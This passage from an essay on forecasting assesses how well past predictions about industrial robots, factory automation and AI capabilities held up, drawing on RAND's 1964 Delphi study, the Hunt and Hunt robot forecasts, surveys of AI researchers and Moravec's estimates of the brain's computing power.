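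Baudin, a manufacturing consultant, objects that the experts also misjudged the direction of the technology. They expected one central computer to run everything, although by 1975 smaller computers and programmable controllers were already taking over industrial control from mainframes. He adds that Merchant seems to have equated manufacturing with metalworking, which is only a fraction of it. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (2007), a review of five decades of American forecasts, found that the technologies that were supposed to integrate factories in the 1980s fell short of expectations, while manufacturers adopted the internet in the 1990s much faster than forecast.

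### 7,000 robots and 1.5 million technicians

The American robot boom of the early 1980s allows a better test, because forecasters gave numbers and the industry's trade association kept counting robots. *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (Hunt and Hunt, 1983) estimated that American factories had 6,800 to 7,000 robots at the end of 1982 and forecast 50,000 to 100,000 by 1990. The two economists worked at the Upjohn Institute, a nonprofit that studies employment. The state of Michigan had asked for the original study because its car workers seemed likely to be replaced first.

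Other forecasts at the time were much larger. Pat Choate warned that 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers, and a similar number of service workers, would probably lose their existing jobs, many of them in the mid to late 1980s. Marvin Cetron and Thomas O'Toole expected as many as 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990. Newsweek printed an estimate that 800,000 people would be making robots by 1990. The US Secretary of Labor told a committee that by 1990 half the workers in any factory might be engineers, technicians and other white-collar specialists.

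None of these forecasts was based on an estimate of how many robots there would be, and Hunt and Hunt showed that simple arithmetic was enough to discredit most of them. Even the most optimistic industry experts expected no more than 150,000 robots in 1990, so 1.5 million technicians would mean ten for every robot. A workforce of 800,000 robot makers would be larger than that of the entire American motor industry in 1983. Choate never calculated how many of the lost jobs would go to robots.

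Robert Ayres and Steven Miller of Carnegie Mellon University did a more careful study. They asked companies that used robots how much of the work in 32 occupations a robot could take over, and 16 replied. They weighted the answers by company size and extended them to similar occupations across manufacturing. They concluded that robots already on sale could theoretically replace about 1 million machine operators, and that robots with simple vision or touch could replace 3 million out of 8 million. They thought this would take at least 20 years, and that it was "conceivable" that more sophisticated robots would replace almost all operators by 2025. That has not happened, but the forecast was not strictly wrong, because it only called the outcome "conceivable". The larger problem is that they estimated how many jobs robots could do without considering whether anyone would buy the robots.

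Hunt and Hunt first estimated how many robots manufacturers would use, and then how many jobs those robots would eliminate. They divided the market into the car industry and all other manufacturing, and the work into welding, assembly, painting, loading machines and everything else. For each combination they estimated a low and a high number of robots, and then added them up. They assumed that the economy would grow by 2% a year in the low case and 3.5% in the high case. They didn't assume a technical breakthrough in either case, because new production methods usually take years to reach the market and longer to spread from one industry to another. Their interviews suggested that a robot replaced one worker per shift, and they assumed two shifts a day, so 50,000 to 100,000 robots would eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs.

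They gave a range because small differences in the growth rate compound quickly. A population of 6,800 robots growing at a rate *g* for eight years reaches 6,800 × (1 + *g*)⁸. This gives 55,470 robots at 30% a year, about 75,000 at Engelberger's expected rate of 35%, and 100,354 at 40%, nearly double the figure at 30%.

The actual number of robots was lower than every forecast they collected. In September 1991 the Associated Press put the number of industrial robots in the United States at 37,000. The table compares the forecasts for 1990 with that count. Because the count came several months after the forecasters' deadline, the comparison if anything makes their forecasts look slightly more accurate than they were.

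| Forecaster | Robots expected in the US in 1990 | Multiple of the actual count |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt, low case | 50,000 | 1.4 |
| Hunt and Hunt, high case | 100,000 | 2.7 |
| Robot Institute of America, the trade association | 75,000–100,000 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | 94,000–95,000 | 2.6 |
| Laura Conigliaro, investment analyst | 122,000 | 3.3 |
| University of Michigan and Society of Manufacturing Engineers, Delphi survey | 150,000 | 4.1 |
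| Joseph Engelberger, Unimation | 150,000 | 4.1 |

Hunt and Hunt correctly predicted that the total would not exceed 100,000, but it fell short of their minimum. Growth from the end of 1982 was about 24% a year, well below the 30% behind their low case. The trade association counted 53,000 robots in the autumn of 1994, according to WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995), so the total reached their minimum about four years late. The magazine Assembly reported an estimate of 158,000 around the end of 2005, so the total reached the two highest forecasts roughly 15 years late.

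Annual sales fell further short of forecasts. The forecasts for 1990 ranged from 21,575 robots to Engelberger's "possibly 40,000". The U.S. Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* records that American customers ordered 1,236 in the third quarter of that year, a rate of about 5,000 a year. Sales were only 10,900 in 1998, according to *UN World Robot Statistics 1999*.

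The forecasts about jobs were much further off. By Hunt and Hunt's rule of two jobs per robot, 37,000 robots would have replaced about 74,000 workers, less than 1% of Choate's lower figure, which also included jobs lost to foreign production. The technicians forecast by Cetron and O'Toole would have outnumbered the robots by 40 to one. The surviving American robot makers employed 1,345 people in 1989, compared with the 800,000 forecast in Newsweek.

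Salesmanship alone does not explain the high forecasts of robot numbers. Engelberger sold robots, but as many as 90% of the Delphi panellists worked for companies that used them, and their forecast was as high as his. Hunt and Hunt had identified many of the obstacles. Factories lacked trained engineers, small companies would not risk their survival on a robot, and managers wanted their money back in two or three years. The robot itself was usually less than 40% of the cost of an installation. Hunt and Hunt still expected growth of at least 30%, probably in part because they gave weight to the car makers' announced plans, which together came to nearly 20,000 robots.

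The Commerce Department's assessment gives further reasons for the slow growth. Early American robots were often too complicated, and buyers expected unrealistic gains in productivity. Unskilled labour was cheaper than a robot for many tasks, and many factories had old machinery that did not work well with robots. Shipments of American-made robots fell by a third between 1984 and 1989, and imports took most of the market. Cincinnati Milacron, Merchant's old employer and by then the largest American robot manufacturer, announced in 1991 that it would sell out to a Swiss-based competitor.

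### General Motors and Tesla

No company's plans mattered more to these forecasts than GM's. It had 302 robots in 1980 and intended to have 14,000 in 1990, more than a third of the number that the whole country turned out to have. The plan, as Hunt and Hunt reproduce it, depended on a change in the kind of work that robots did:

| Task | GM robots in 1980 | Planned for 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Welding | 138 | 2,700 |
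| Painting | 47 | 1,500 |
| Assembly | 17 | 5,000 |
| Loading machines | 68 | 4,000 |
| Moving parts | 32 | 800 |

Welding and painting were proven uses for robots. Assembly was expected to become the largest, although most assembly work was still far too complex for them. A robot might have to put together 8 to 16 parts perfectly every time for 14 hours a day. GM intended to install about three quarters of its assembly robots after 1985, and Hunt and Hunt inferred that it was waiting for better technology, a reorganised factory floor or both.

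Roger Smith, GM's chairman from 1981 to 1990, spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment and formed a joint venture with Fanuc to make robots. His showcase, the Detroit-Hamtramck plant, opened in 1985 with robots for welding, painting and assembly, and driverless carts to deliver parts. Accounts of its early months describe painting robots that sprayed each other and production lines that stopped while technicians looked for software faults. Robots already painted well elsewhere, so their limits cannot explain all of the trouble. GM had started up many new systems at once, and a fault in one could stop the others. Machines from different suppliers often could not exchange data, and the company spent years promoting a common standard to fix this.

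The car makers then cut their orders. GMFanuc, the joint venture, lost $90 million in orders, and its sales fell to $103 million in 1987. The customers blamed slow car sales and a shortage of cash, so disappointment with the robots was not the only reason. But GM could also compare its automated factories with a plant in Fremont, California, that it had reopened with Toyota in 1984. Toyota ran the plant with fairly ordinary equipment and its own methods of organising work, and Fremont soon became one of GM's most productive plants.

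Tesla bought the Fremont plant in 2010 and repeated part of GM's experience there. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wanted a highly automated line for the Model 3 and planned to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017. In April 2018 Musk said that the excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated." Tesla reached 5,000 a week six months late, after taking out some of the automation.

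Several tasks had gone wrong. Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyors that was supposed to bring parts to the line but did not work. People had to step in during the automated production of battery modules. A robot that laid fluffy glass-fibre mats on top of the battery pack often failed to pick them up or put them in the right place. A mat bends differently each time, like the towels that the Berkeley robot folded, so a stored movement does not reliably bring the gripper to the mat's edge. Tesla then tested cars without the mats, found no difference in noise, and stopped fitting them. This was a change to the product, which Diebold had said automation might require.

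To raise output quickly, Tesla put up a large tent beside the factory and built a simpler assembly line in it, where people did most of the work. It kept the robots that welded the car bodies.

### Welding, painting and machining in the dark

Welding stayed automated through both retreats because it suits a machine that repeats the same movements. The steel panels of a car body are rigid and nearly identical, and clamps hold them in the same position each time, so the robot can follow a stored path to each weld. Much of the money goes into delivering and positioning the panels. Hunt and Hunt cite a typical body-welding system of the early 1980s that cost $2.5 million, including $850,000 for its 12 robots. The fixtures that held the panels cost $250,000, the conveyors cost $150,000, and designing, assembling and testing the system cost $500,000.

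Painting has similar advantages. The car body moves along a known path, and a spray gun does not have to grip anything. Robots also save paint, give a more consistent finish and spare people from unhealthy work. By 1991 GMFanuc was also preparing robots for one step of assembly, in which they would use suction cups to lift panes of glass and set them in the window openings of cars and trucks. Unlike Tesla's mats, the panes are rigid and have known shapes.

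Lights-out factories are most common in machining. During the day, a worker clamps blocks of metal to standard pallets. At night, a robot or shuttle loads each pallet into a machine tool, which follows its program, changes its own cutters and can measure the finished part. The machine never has to find or identify the metal. Fanuc has said that robots at one of its Japanese factories, which make other robots, can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. People still design the products, plan the work and repair the machines, so only the factory floor runs without workers, and only for a limited time.

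Most of the new examples are in China. The electronics company Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024 and says the plant can run around the clock without production workers and make 10 million phones a year. A phone is more intricate than a car frame, but the factory makes a few rigid models in enormous numbers, so Xiaomi has good reason to build equipment specifically for them.

National figures depend less on a company's description of itself. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The United States came second with almost 38,500, its third-highest annual total but still slightly below the 40,000 that Engelberger had thought possible for 1990. The federation expects installations worldwide to rise to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000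 in 2029.

Three industries account for 72% of Chinese robot purchases. Electrical and electronics manufacturers installed 96,400, car makers 78,900, and metal and machinery companies 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The car industry has long led in other countries. In 1999 it had five to ten times as many robots per worker as the rest of manufacturing, according to *World survey reports boom in robot investment*, and Japanese car makers had one robot for every six production workers.

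Robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, shows how far whole countries have gone. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* gives the federation's figures for 2025:

| Country | Robots per 10,000 employees | Employees per robot |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 9 |
| Singapore | 873 | 11 |
| Germany | 469 | 21 |
| Japan | 452 | 22 |
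| United States | 323 | 31 |
| China | 193 | 52 |
| World | 152 | 66 |

Even South Korean manufacturing has about nine employees for each robot, which is hard to reconcile with the old picture of an industry without workers. China buys huge numbers of robots but ranks only nineteenth in robot density because it has so many factory workers, though its density rose by 147% in five years. The trend can also reverse. Japan installed more than 60,000 robots in 1990, its peak for the decade, and by 1998 it was retiring more than it installed.

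But density is an imperfect measure of automation because it leaves out machines that are not robots. The A. O. Smith plant, which made 133 car frames a day per worker, would have scored zero. A country could have many lights-out bottling lines and few robots. The figures can show that robots are far from replacing the manufacturing workforce, but not how many production lines run unattended.

On the successful lines, parts arrive in known positions, most of them are rigid, and the company makes enough of each product to pay for the fixtures, programs and testing. A welding line can handle several car models if each has its own stored program and the control system can identify the next body. Unplanned variation, such as a bent part or a tangled cable, is much harder to handle, and people have usually dealt with it.

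These conditions help explain the successes, but they do not guarantee success. Hamtramck and Fremont were also structured environments, built for a small range of products, and their owners had plenty of money. GM ran into trouble when it tried to start many new systems at once, and Tesla when it automated tasks that people had been doing cheaply and well. Both companies could return the failed tasks to human workers, which made a partly automated factory a better business than a fully automated one that kept stopping.

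## Did the same forecasters do better on computing than on robots?

Forecasters expected robot servants and automatic factories decades too early, but they may have been too optimistic about every technology. A fairer test compares what the same people predicted at the same time about robots and about computers. Their robot dates should be too early by more than their computer dates if robots are a special case, and by a similar amount if the forecasters were optimistic about technology in general.

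### The RAND panels of 1964

An early Delphi survey by the RAND Corporation allows this comparison. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of these worked for RAND or advised it. The outsiders included Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov, whose own forecast about robots that year was more cautious.

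Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each received four questionnaires, about two months apart. Members of the automation panel first suggested developments, then estimated how likely each was to happen in various periods. Gordon and Helmer used the answers to work out the year by which each member gave each development an even chance of happening. They took the median of those years and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. Later questionnaires also asked dissenters for their reasons.

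The automation panel was small, and its participants changed from round to round. Its participation figures imply a total of 26 people, of whom four answered all four questionnaires and 11 answered only one. The last round drew 19 replies. Opinions also converged less than on the science, space and weapons panels. When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question about automation, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank to 73% of its original width, compared with 60% to 63% on the other three panels.

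The table compares some of the forecasts with what happened. The forecasts all come from the automation panel, except the 1972 date, which comes from the science panel. Gordon and Helmer printed most of the dates only as peaks on a bar chart, so some medians may be off by a year or so.

| Event | Median date | What happened | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated language translators | 1972 | The US Air Force was using rough machine translation by 1970, and free translation reached the web in 1997 | None to 25 years |
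| Automation of office work and services, displacing 25% of the work force | 1975 | American clerical employment kept growing | Missed, with no clear later date |
| Automated look-up of legal information | 1978 | The Lexis search service went on sale in 1973 | 5 years early |
| Language translator with correct grammar | 1978 | General online translation became fairly fluent around 2016 | About 38 years |
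| Widespread robot services for refuse collection, as "household slaves", as sewer inspectors and so on | 1988 | No robot servant is in widespread use | 38 years and rising |
| Machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | ChatGPT scored 155 on verbal questions in 2023 | 33 years |

The panel did well on legal research, which mostly required a computer to search stored text for words. Computers could already do that in 1964, and lawyers needed only cheaper storage and a terminal in the office. Grammatical translation and IQ tests need something closer to understanding, and the panel's forecasts for them were off by almost as much as its forecasts for robots. The robots' delay is still growing, but judging by the computing forecasts in the table, the panel seems to have misjudged computers too.

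These misses were large even by the panel's own estimate of its uncertainty. Gordon and Helmer found that if the median date for an event was *x* years away, the middle half of the answers ran on average from about 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years away. The median date for robots was 24 years away, so the middle half of the answers would typically have run from 1980 to 2004. Three of the panels, including automation, also gave the year by which they were 90% confident that an event would have happened, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance year. That would put 90% confidence at about 1989 for grammatical translation, 2007 for robot services and 2011 for the IQ test. None of the three had happened by its date. The multiplier is an average over many events, so the panel's actual answers for these three may have been different.

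The panel expected robot services two years before the IQ machine, but the IQ machine came first. This reversal is harder to explain by general optimism, because someone equally hopeful about everything should still put the dates in the right order, even if all of them are wrong. However, two years is a small difference in such long-range forecasts, and one reversed pair would be weak evidence without others like it.

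The robot item is also hard to score because its wording puts refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection under one date, although the jobs have little in common. Camera vehicles inspect sewers, usually with a person steering them, and many refuse lorries lift bins with a mechanical arm that the driver controls. In their summary of the world of 2000, Gordon and Helmer expected "many menial robot services". They mentioned household robots only in their picture of 2100, which they offered as conceivable developments, not as a forecast. They may have suspected that housework would take longer than the other jobs, but the panel's median gives no separate date for it. The panel took the prospect seriously enough to consider laws protecting household and service jobs from automation, but rated them undesirable and almost useless against unemployment.

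Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous. The answers to the IQ question changed each time they reworded it. They first asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked about the IQ test instead, and the median answer was 1995. In the last round they explained that the machine only had to respond to questions printed in English, "possibly accompanied by diagrams", and the median moved to 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. The psychologist Eka Roivainen, who tested ChatGPT for Scientific American in 2023, used only the verbal part of a standard adult test, so a scorer who requires the machine to handle diagrams would choose a somewhat later date for when the forecast came true.

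The office forecast has a similar problem. The phrase "current work force" could mean office workers or all workers, though the forecast for 1975 was wrong on either reading. Computers eventually took over much of the typing and filing, but many of the people who would have done it found other office work, so it is hard to name a year by which automation had displaced a quarter of the work force. The panel also expected managers and national planners to make widespread use of automatic decision-making by 1979. Software now sets many prices and approves many loans, but no government lets software make its economic plans. These computing forecasts depended on what organisations would choose to do with computers.

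Some physical machines arrived roughly on time. The list is in order of median date, and the position of automated rapid transit implies a date of 1978 or 1979. London's Victoria line had opened in 1968 with trains that ran automatically between stations while an attendant worked the doors, and a line in Kobe, Japan, ran without drivers from 1981. A train stays on its track, so it has to handle far fewer situations than a robot in a kitchen. The panel put automated highways and self-steering cars after 1990, correctly expecting them later than the trains.

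*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short look back at the study for RAND, lists automated translators among the many predictions that came true. They did arrive, but the listing leaves out that they came later than forecast. The RAND experts also expected some changes too late. Bauman notes that the population panel expected about 8 billion people in 2100, but the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020.

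### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Three years later, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a larger set of forecasts in *The Year 2000* (1967). Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel score all 100.

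Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains the method. Eight experts from industry and universities independently gave each forecast a mark from 1 to 5:

1. "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true
2. "Okay", for a good prediction that had come true
3. "Not Yet", for something that might still happen
4. "Oops", for a prediction that was just wrong
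5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the 100 forecasts met that standard. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were accurate, compared with about 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, which included transport, defence, materials, health and aerospace.

Forecasts outside computing must have been less accurate than the overall average. If 10 of the 100 forecasts concerned computers and communication, 8 of them would have been correct, leaving 37 correct out of the other 90, or 41%. If there were 20, the rest would score 36%. The gap is therefore about 40 percentage points and depends little on how broadly the field is defined.

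That is a big difference, but most of the failures had nothing to do with robots. Four forecasts got the worst marks: human hibernation for hours or days, hibernation for months or years, the use of nuclear explosives for mining and other peaceful purposes, and cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles. The most successful were cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and a range of uses for lasers. Albright's result shows that Kahn and Wiener predicted computing better than they predicted technology in general. Three items on the list bear more directly on robots:

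- *Item 25* was "automated or more mechanized housekeeping and home maintenance". The word "or" makes it almost impossible to fail, because microwave ovens and better washing machines had made housekeeping more mechanised well before 2000. The first robot vacuums reached the shops just after the deadline.
- *Item 54* was automated grocery and department stores. An American grocer had tried one in the 1930s, so the idea was old. In 2000 people still stocked the shelves and worked the tills almost everywhere.
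- *Item 55* was the extensive use of robots and machines "slaved" to humans. Engineers of the time used the word for mechanical arms that copied an operator's movements, for example behind the shielding of a nuclear laboratory. By 2000 such machines also worked under the sea and in a few operating theatres. If the item means robot servants that obey orders, it was wrong.

Depending on how strictly they are scored, anywhere from none to two of the three robot forecasts could count as correct, so the list gives no reliable success rate for robots to compare with the 80% for computing. The two parts of another item seem to have turned out differently. Kahn and Wiener expected home computers that would run the household and communicate with the outside world. By 2000 millions of families were sending email, but hardly any had a computer that ran the household.

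The scoring also has weaknesses. Muehlhauser points out that the marks are only a ranking, so averaging them is technically improper, though he doubts that it changes the overall result much. Averaging can matter for a single forecast. If four judges thought a forecast had come true brilliantly and four thought it had not happened yet, the average would be exactly 2, and the forecast would count as accurate. The judges also differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted. They agreed most on plain statements, such as the one about satellite broadcasts, and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

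Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each innovation was, so we can't tell how much foresight the correct forecasts required. Big companies already relied on computers in 1967, so predicting that most businesses would use them was safer than predicting human hibernation. Part of the 40-point gap may come from Kahn and Wiener choosing bolder predictions in other fields.

The forecasters seem to have been about equally confident across the list, though. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates behind it. They separately listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of one to five and five to one are probabilities of 17% and 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they must have given each of the main 100 more than 83%. On that reading, a success rate of 45% shows extreme overconfidence. In computing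 and communication, about 80% correct is close to the confidence they expressed, so nearly all the overconfidence was in other fields. The "less likely" list included "true" artificial intelligence, so they did not treat everything a computer might do as a safe bet.

Albright credits the success in computing to trends that were already visible in 1967. Components were getting more capable and cheaper, which let more people experiment with them and kept the improvement going. A forecaster could extend the trend and ask what people would do with the result. This explains why cheap communication was predictable, but it would not have given a date for fluent translation, because nobody in 1967 knew how much computing power or what program that would require. Albright's explanation fits the RAND results fairly well, since the panels succeeded with a task that needed more of the same machinery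 and failed with tasks that needed an unknown method, whether or not the task involved a robot.

### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

More recent surveys cover narrower tasks. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) reports the 352 replies. To succeed at laundry, a machine had to fold clothes as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee. For Lego, it had to assemble any set from the pieces and instructions, using robot hardware not specialised for the task. The table gives the median forecast dates for an even chance of success.

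| Task | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | Missed. Robots have since folded varied clothes, but mostly more slowly than people |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Done by about 2021 |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2024 | Missed |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Done by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition | 2050 | Done by 2025 |
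| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | AI systems now prove results of this standard |

The four tasks that needed only text were achieved earlier than forecast, while the two that needed hands came later. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its mathematics model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best human score was 90. That was 25 years ahead of the median forecast. The journal item also required the machine to choose its own theorems, and people still pose many of the problems, so a strict scorer might not count it as achieved. Even then, the forecast would be right only if closing the remaining gap took more than 30 years.

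The researchers' errors about computing were therefore much larger than their error about laundry, which is less than five years overdue. Judged by year alone, the 2016 survey was less accurate on mathematics than on robots. The researchers expected too much of robot hands and too little of software, so a uniform level of optimism cannot explain both errors.

They also got the order wrong, as the RAND panel had. They expected a machine to fold laundry about two years before it could write simple Python and about four years before it could write a good history essay, but the Python and the essays came first. This mistake is better evidence than the RAND panel's because the questions were more precise and the experts had seen working examples. A research robot had been folding towels since 2010, while no program in 2016 could write a coherent essay. The researchers may have assumed that a task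 was nearly solved once a robot could do it slowly.

The medians still call for some caution because each respondent saw only a few of the tasks, so each median rests on a few dozen answers. The organisers assigned the tasks at random, so it is unlikely that the laundry question went only to optimists. A more serious problem is that the respondents were specialists in machine learning, and many had probably never worked with a robot. Roboticists might have given laundry a later date. But inexperience with robots doesn't fully explain the errors, because the researchers missed by decades on software, which was their own subject.

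Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, with 2,778 researchers taking part in the second round. They also asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer moved from 2060 to 2047 between the two rounds, while the dates for individual tasks that appeared in both became only about a year earlier on average. When they asked about machines fully taking over every occupation, the median was 2116. That is 69 years later than the date for every task, although the two should be close together because an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

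Forecasts about housework depend on the forecaster as well as the question. On average, 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan estimated that within ten years machines could take over 39% of the time spent on 17 kinds of housework and care. The Japanese men were notably more pessimistic than the rest. It is too early to judge the accuracy of these estimates.

### Larger studies of old forecasts

Comparing a few famous forecasts may mislead, because people remember the ones that were spectacularly right or wrong. Studies that score many forecasts by the same rules avoid some of this bias. They generally find that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when.

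Japan's government has commissioned large Delphi surveys of science and technology since 1971 and has gone back to check their forecasts. Some 20 years after the first survey, about two thirds of its topics had come true at least in part, but well under half had come true in full. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast and asked them to review their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. This one case does not show whether the forecasts were more accurate on some subjects than on others.

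Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared forecasts on different subjects in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They scored hundreds of forecasts and tested nine possible influences on accuracy, of which only two had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts based on numerical methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than those based on judgement, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasters were as likely to predict events too late as too early.

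They also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technology were more accurate than forecasts about other subjects, though their data did not explain why. This counts against the view that robots are uniquely hard to predict, but it does not settle the matter. Such a broad category can include military drones and factory arms, and forecasts about those are often short-range estimates for machines that already exist. The fairly accurate forecasts of domestic robot numbers that the UN and the industry's federation made in 2004 were also of this kind. Forecasts of a household servant have almost always been long-range, based on judgement, and about a machine that nobody had yet built, and such forecasts do badly in other fields too.

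## What does Moravec's paradox explain, and what does it leave out?

The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 wrongly expected machines to fold laundry before they could write simple Python. Moravec's paradox is the usual explanation for this kind of mistake. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was "comparatively easy" to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

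Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". His remark is a warning about self-knowledge and doesn't rank tasks by difficulty. The psychologist Steven Pinker turned the observation into a general rule in *The Language Instinct* (1994), writing that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was "that the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Pinker's version is the most memorable but also the hardest to defend, because many problems are hard for both people and computers.

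Even Moravec's narrower comparison overstated what computers could do. Programs in 1988 played good checkers and could solve some kinds of test puzzles, but none could take a whole IQ test in ordinary English. ChatGPT scored high on the verbal part of an IQ test 35 years later.

### Why effortless skills are hard to copy

Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. The argument in Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, has roughly four steps:

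1. For hundreds of millions of years, animals survived by seeing and moving well, so natural selection organised large parts of the brain very efficiently for those jobs.
2. Those parts work without conscious effort, and nearly everyone has them, so people take seeing and walking for granted.
3. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. The brain does it slowly and badly, so people notice the effort and admire anyone who does it well.
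4. A computer has no such history. To make it see, engineers have to reproduce the results of all that selection, while a fairly short program may be enough for some kinds of reasoning.

Human performance can be a low standard for computers to beat, as it is in arithmetic. William Shanks spent several years calculating π by hand to 707 decimal places, but when he published the result in 1873, every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits. Computers were much worse than people at handling objects. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers, and the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Reasoning programs were by then working at about the level of first-year university students.

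Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that people also misjudge difficulty because they tend to compare the best performers with ordinary ones. Mathematics looks hard because some mathematicians are ten times as productive as others. Picking up a cup looks easy because almost everybody does it about equally well, but that may only mean that evolution has already brought everyone close to the same high standard.

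By 1965, programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems. A forecaster who judged a task's difficulty by how much effort it takes people could have concluded that the hard part of AI was nearly done. That year Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". No machine could do so in 1985, and at the end of 2026, 41 years after that deadline, none can do all the work of a plumber or a cleaner.

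In an exchange of comments (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), Moravec wrote that Simon, his colleague Allen Newell, John McCarthy and their followers had made "a giant mistake" by trying to reach full intelligence through "the conscious surface of human thought". This fits Simon's forecast well, though we can't tell from a single sentence how he arrived at the date. It fits McCarthy less well, because his 1978 list of what a domestic robot lacked included vision, movement and common sense. McCarthy and Moravec disagreed more about the remedy. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy, his academic adviser, thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec thought AI mainly needed much faster computers, and tried to calculate how much faster.

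### From the retina to the brain

The calculation starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand it well and robot vision programs do some of the same work. The version published in Scientific American in 1999, by Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, goes as follows:

- The retina covers about a million small regions of an image and checks each for edges or motion about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
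- An efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
- The brain weighs 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much as the 0.02 grams of image-processing tissue in the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 75,000 gives 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounded up to 100 million.

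Moravec based the date on the trend in computing. A typical personal computer of 1999 was about a million times too slow, and a millionfold increase takes 20 doublings. That is 20 years if speed doubles every year, 30 if it doubles every 18 months and 40 if it doubles every two years. Moravec allowed 30 or 40 years. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he had been a little more optimistic, predicting that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

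The step from retina to brain is the weakest. It assumes that a gram of brain does about as much computing as a gram of retina, and that programs for planning a meal would be as efficient as programs for finding edges. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, another version of the argument, calls this "a risky extrapolation". Moravec's estimate rose from about a trillion operations a second in the early 1970s to 10 trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the late 1990s. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec thought that engineers could close the gap in a decade, but ten years later *Mind Children* predicted the hardware for around 2020 or 2030.

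Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about one thirtieth of that estimate. The result fits the estimate if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec called plausible. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

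Moravec also used the argument to explain the old disappointments. Between 1960 and 1990 most AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS, because research groups bought cheaper computers as prices fell. In his view, researchers had spent 30 years trying to get human abilities from machines with the computing power of an insect, so their failure was weak evidence about what faster machines would do. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether it followed that a research field should give supercomputers to a few people and fire the rest. Few researchers would accept that, presumably because they think new ideas matter as well as speed.

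### Lizards by 2010

Moravec expected robots to repeat the evolution of animal minds in four generations. The table combines the dates from 1991 with the computing requirements from 1999.

| Generation | Dates | MIPS | What the robots would do | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2000–2010 | 5,000 | Almost any simple chore, by following fixed programs | Missed |
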